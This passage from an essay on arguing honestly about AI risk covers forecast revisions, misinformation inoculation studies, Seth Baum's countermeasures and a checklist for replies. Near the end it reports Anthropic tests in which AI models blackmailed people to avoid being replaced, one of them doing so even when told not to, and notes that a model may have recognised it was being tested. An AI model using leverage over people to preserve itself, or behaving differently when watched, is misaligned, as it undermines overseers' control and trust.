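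Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave a good example of a public revision. In 2020 she estimated a 15% chance that by 2036 AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and a 50% chance that it would do so by about 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she raised the chance by 2036 to 35% and moved the 50% date to 2040. She gave the old and new figures together and listed her reasons, including that deep learning had kept improving without hitting an obvious limit and that she now pictured a lower bar, AI that could automate AI research. Readers could see that part of the change came from new evidence and part from a different idea of what she was predicting, which the new dates alone would not have shown.

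A critic may say that people who keep moving their forecast dates don't know what they are talking about, and sometimes that is fair. If a forecaster's date slips by a year every year, she should have predicted the slip and included it in her forecast.

### Inoculation and its limits

Inoculation works like a vaccine. People learn that someone may try to mislead them, see a weakened example and hear what is wrong with it. Like a rebuttal, it can address one false claim or a general method of misleading people. The tester could tell a public meeting, "You may hear that this bill would jail programmers for honest mistakes. Here is the clause," and then read it out.

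Warning people about manipulative techniques has a modest effect. Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made short videos about techniques such as false choices and scapegoating, and showed them as advertisements on YouTube. When asked about an example within a day, viewers were about 5% better at recognising the technique than people who hadn't seen the videos. The gain is small, but an advertisement can reach millions. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2025) followed 11,759 people in five experiments and found that the effects of written and video warnings could last a month. The effect of an online game faded sooner, and reminders helped the effects last.

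Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) found a more serious problem when they reanalysed five studies of two games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, which teach players the tricks of people who spread misinformation. The original researchers had reported that players rated false news as less reliable after playing. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham measured separately how well players told true news from false and how inclined they were to call anything false. When the true and false items were comparable, players had become more suspicious of both but no better at telling them apart.

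In an invented example of the effect of such training, a comment thread contains 20 derailing comments and 80 honest ones. Before a workshop, a moderator flags 12 of the derailing comments and 16 of the honest ones. Afterwards she flags 16 derailing comments and 32 honest ones. The organisers can advertise that she now catches 80% of derailment instead of 60%. But she also wrongly flags 16 more honest comments as derailment, and only a third of the comments she flags are derailment, down from 43%. By the usual statistical measure, she is no better at telling the two apart than before.

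Other researchers dispute how general the problem is. A later analysis by Almog Simchon and colleagues, including van der Linden, pooled 33 experiments and found that inoculation improved people's ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more distrustful overall. Van der Linden helped develop these games, so he has a stake in the answer, but the analysis covers far more experiments than the five Modirrousta-Galian and Higham examined. The result may depend on the type of training.

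None of these studies taught people to spot sealioning or whataboutism, where honest and dishonest examples are even harder to tell apart. A course that does should use equal numbers of honest and dishonest examples, tell people after each answer whether they were right, and count false accusations as well as correct ones. Said Achmiz's question about making cider and the objection that SB 1047 asked officers to swear to vague judgements would make good test items, because both are annoying but reasonable. The course should also teach people to ask for one claim to settle, which does no harm if they were wrong to suspect bad faith.

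Opponents can also inoculate audiences against safety arguments, and safety advocates make this easier when they overstate their findings. If a listener hears "96% of AIs blackmail people" and then learns how the test worked, she has received a weak version of the safety argument together with its refutation. She may then discount the next finding, even if it is sound.

### Baum's five countermeasures

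In 2018, Seth Baum asked whether doubt about superintelligence could become a political tool. His paper *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, published the same year, proposed five ways to prevent false claims about superintelligence: educating prominent people who speak on the subject, making misinformation harmful to the reputation of those who spread it, mobilising against institutions that spread it, steering the media towards constructive debates, and setting legal requirements.

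Educating prominent people is the least risky. A private note to Atkins about what the models had permission to do might have corrected her without embarrassing her. Steering journalists towards constructive debates is also reasonable if advocates suggest capable opponents. Advocates who suggest only friendly opponents are doing what industry allies suspect the journalism fellowships of doing.

Legal requirements are dangerous if they cover opinions about the future. Someone would have to rule on whether a forecast was misinformation, and the current US president has called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. A narrower duty, such as not lying to a regulator about test results, covers facts that a court can check.

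The threat of reputational damage can discourage false claims. Before the 2012 election, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent letters to state legislators in nine American states, reminding them that fact-checkers could damage their reputations. Those legislators were less likely than others to have their accuracy publicly questioned. But the letters concerned statements that a fact-checker could look up, whereas much of what people say about superintelligence is prediction. An honest sceptic who expects to be shamed may also keep quiet. Yampolskiy, who wants people to call out denial of AI risk, later wrote with a co-author that they could not in good faith say whether a sceptic had a hidden motive.

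The Wire by Acutus also harmed John Sherman's reputation when it asked his clients whether they planned to keep working with him. This was intimidation because it threatened his income from unrelated work and gave him no way to end the matter by correcting what he had said. A fair critic quotes the false sentence, addresses the person who said it, and stops once they correct it. Even that may be too much for someone with forty followers, who is less able to respond than a senator or a company with a press office.

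Mobilising against an institution carries the same risk on a larger scale. The backlash can also hit the wrong target. Anthropic's report drew bad headlines that a company running the same test would have avoided by hiding the result. Fortune asked whether the reaction would discourage other companies from being as open.

### A checklist for replies

Before posting, an advocate can check five things.

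1. **The objection.** Has she answered the best version of what the other person said, in words he would accept?
2. **Sources.** Can a reader follow each factual claim to where it came from?
3. **Interests.** Has she mentioned any money or connection that bears on this claim?
4. **Corrections.** If she got something wrong earlier, has she said so in the place where she said it? She should leave the old wording visible, or the replies beneath it will make no sense.
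5. **Tactics.** Would she object if an opponent used the same method on her?

Suppose a man writes in the tester's thread that the researchers rigged the blackmail study by repeating it until the AI did what they wanted. The tester is tired, and the day before she wrote that 96% of AI systems blackmail people. She replies, "It's been proven over and over. 96% of AIs will blackmail you to stay alive, every expert is terrified, and the only people denying it are on Big Tech's payroll. Why don't you care about the kids chatbots have hurt?"

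This reply fails every check. She ignores his correct point about the repeated attempts. She gives no source, and 96% was the rate for particular models in one scenario. "Every expert" is false. She accuses him of being paid without disclosing her own group's funding, and she repeats yesterday's error instead of correcting it. Her last sentence is whataboutism, which she complained about when somebody used the same children against her.

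An hour later she deletes the draft and writes, "You're right that Anthropic reworked the scenario many times and blocked the model's other options, so the 96% doesn't tell us how often this happens in real life. But nobody told the model to blackmail anyone. When Claude Opus 4 was told not to use personal affairs as leverage, it still did in 37% of runs. Newer Claude models pass this test, though Anthropic thinks at least one of them could tell it was a test. That's why I'd like outsiders to run tests the models haven't seen. Anthropic's write-up is linked below. My group gets a third of its money from Coefficient Giving, whose main donor has invested in Anthropic. I also misstated the 96% figure yesterday and have added a correction there."

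The new version is more than twice as long, and some readers will stop after the first sentence. Because that sentence concedes the man's point, they may think she has lost. If this worries her, she can begin with the 37% and concede the point right after, as long as she keeps both. The man may correctly answer that the 37% came from the same artificial scenario, and she should agree.
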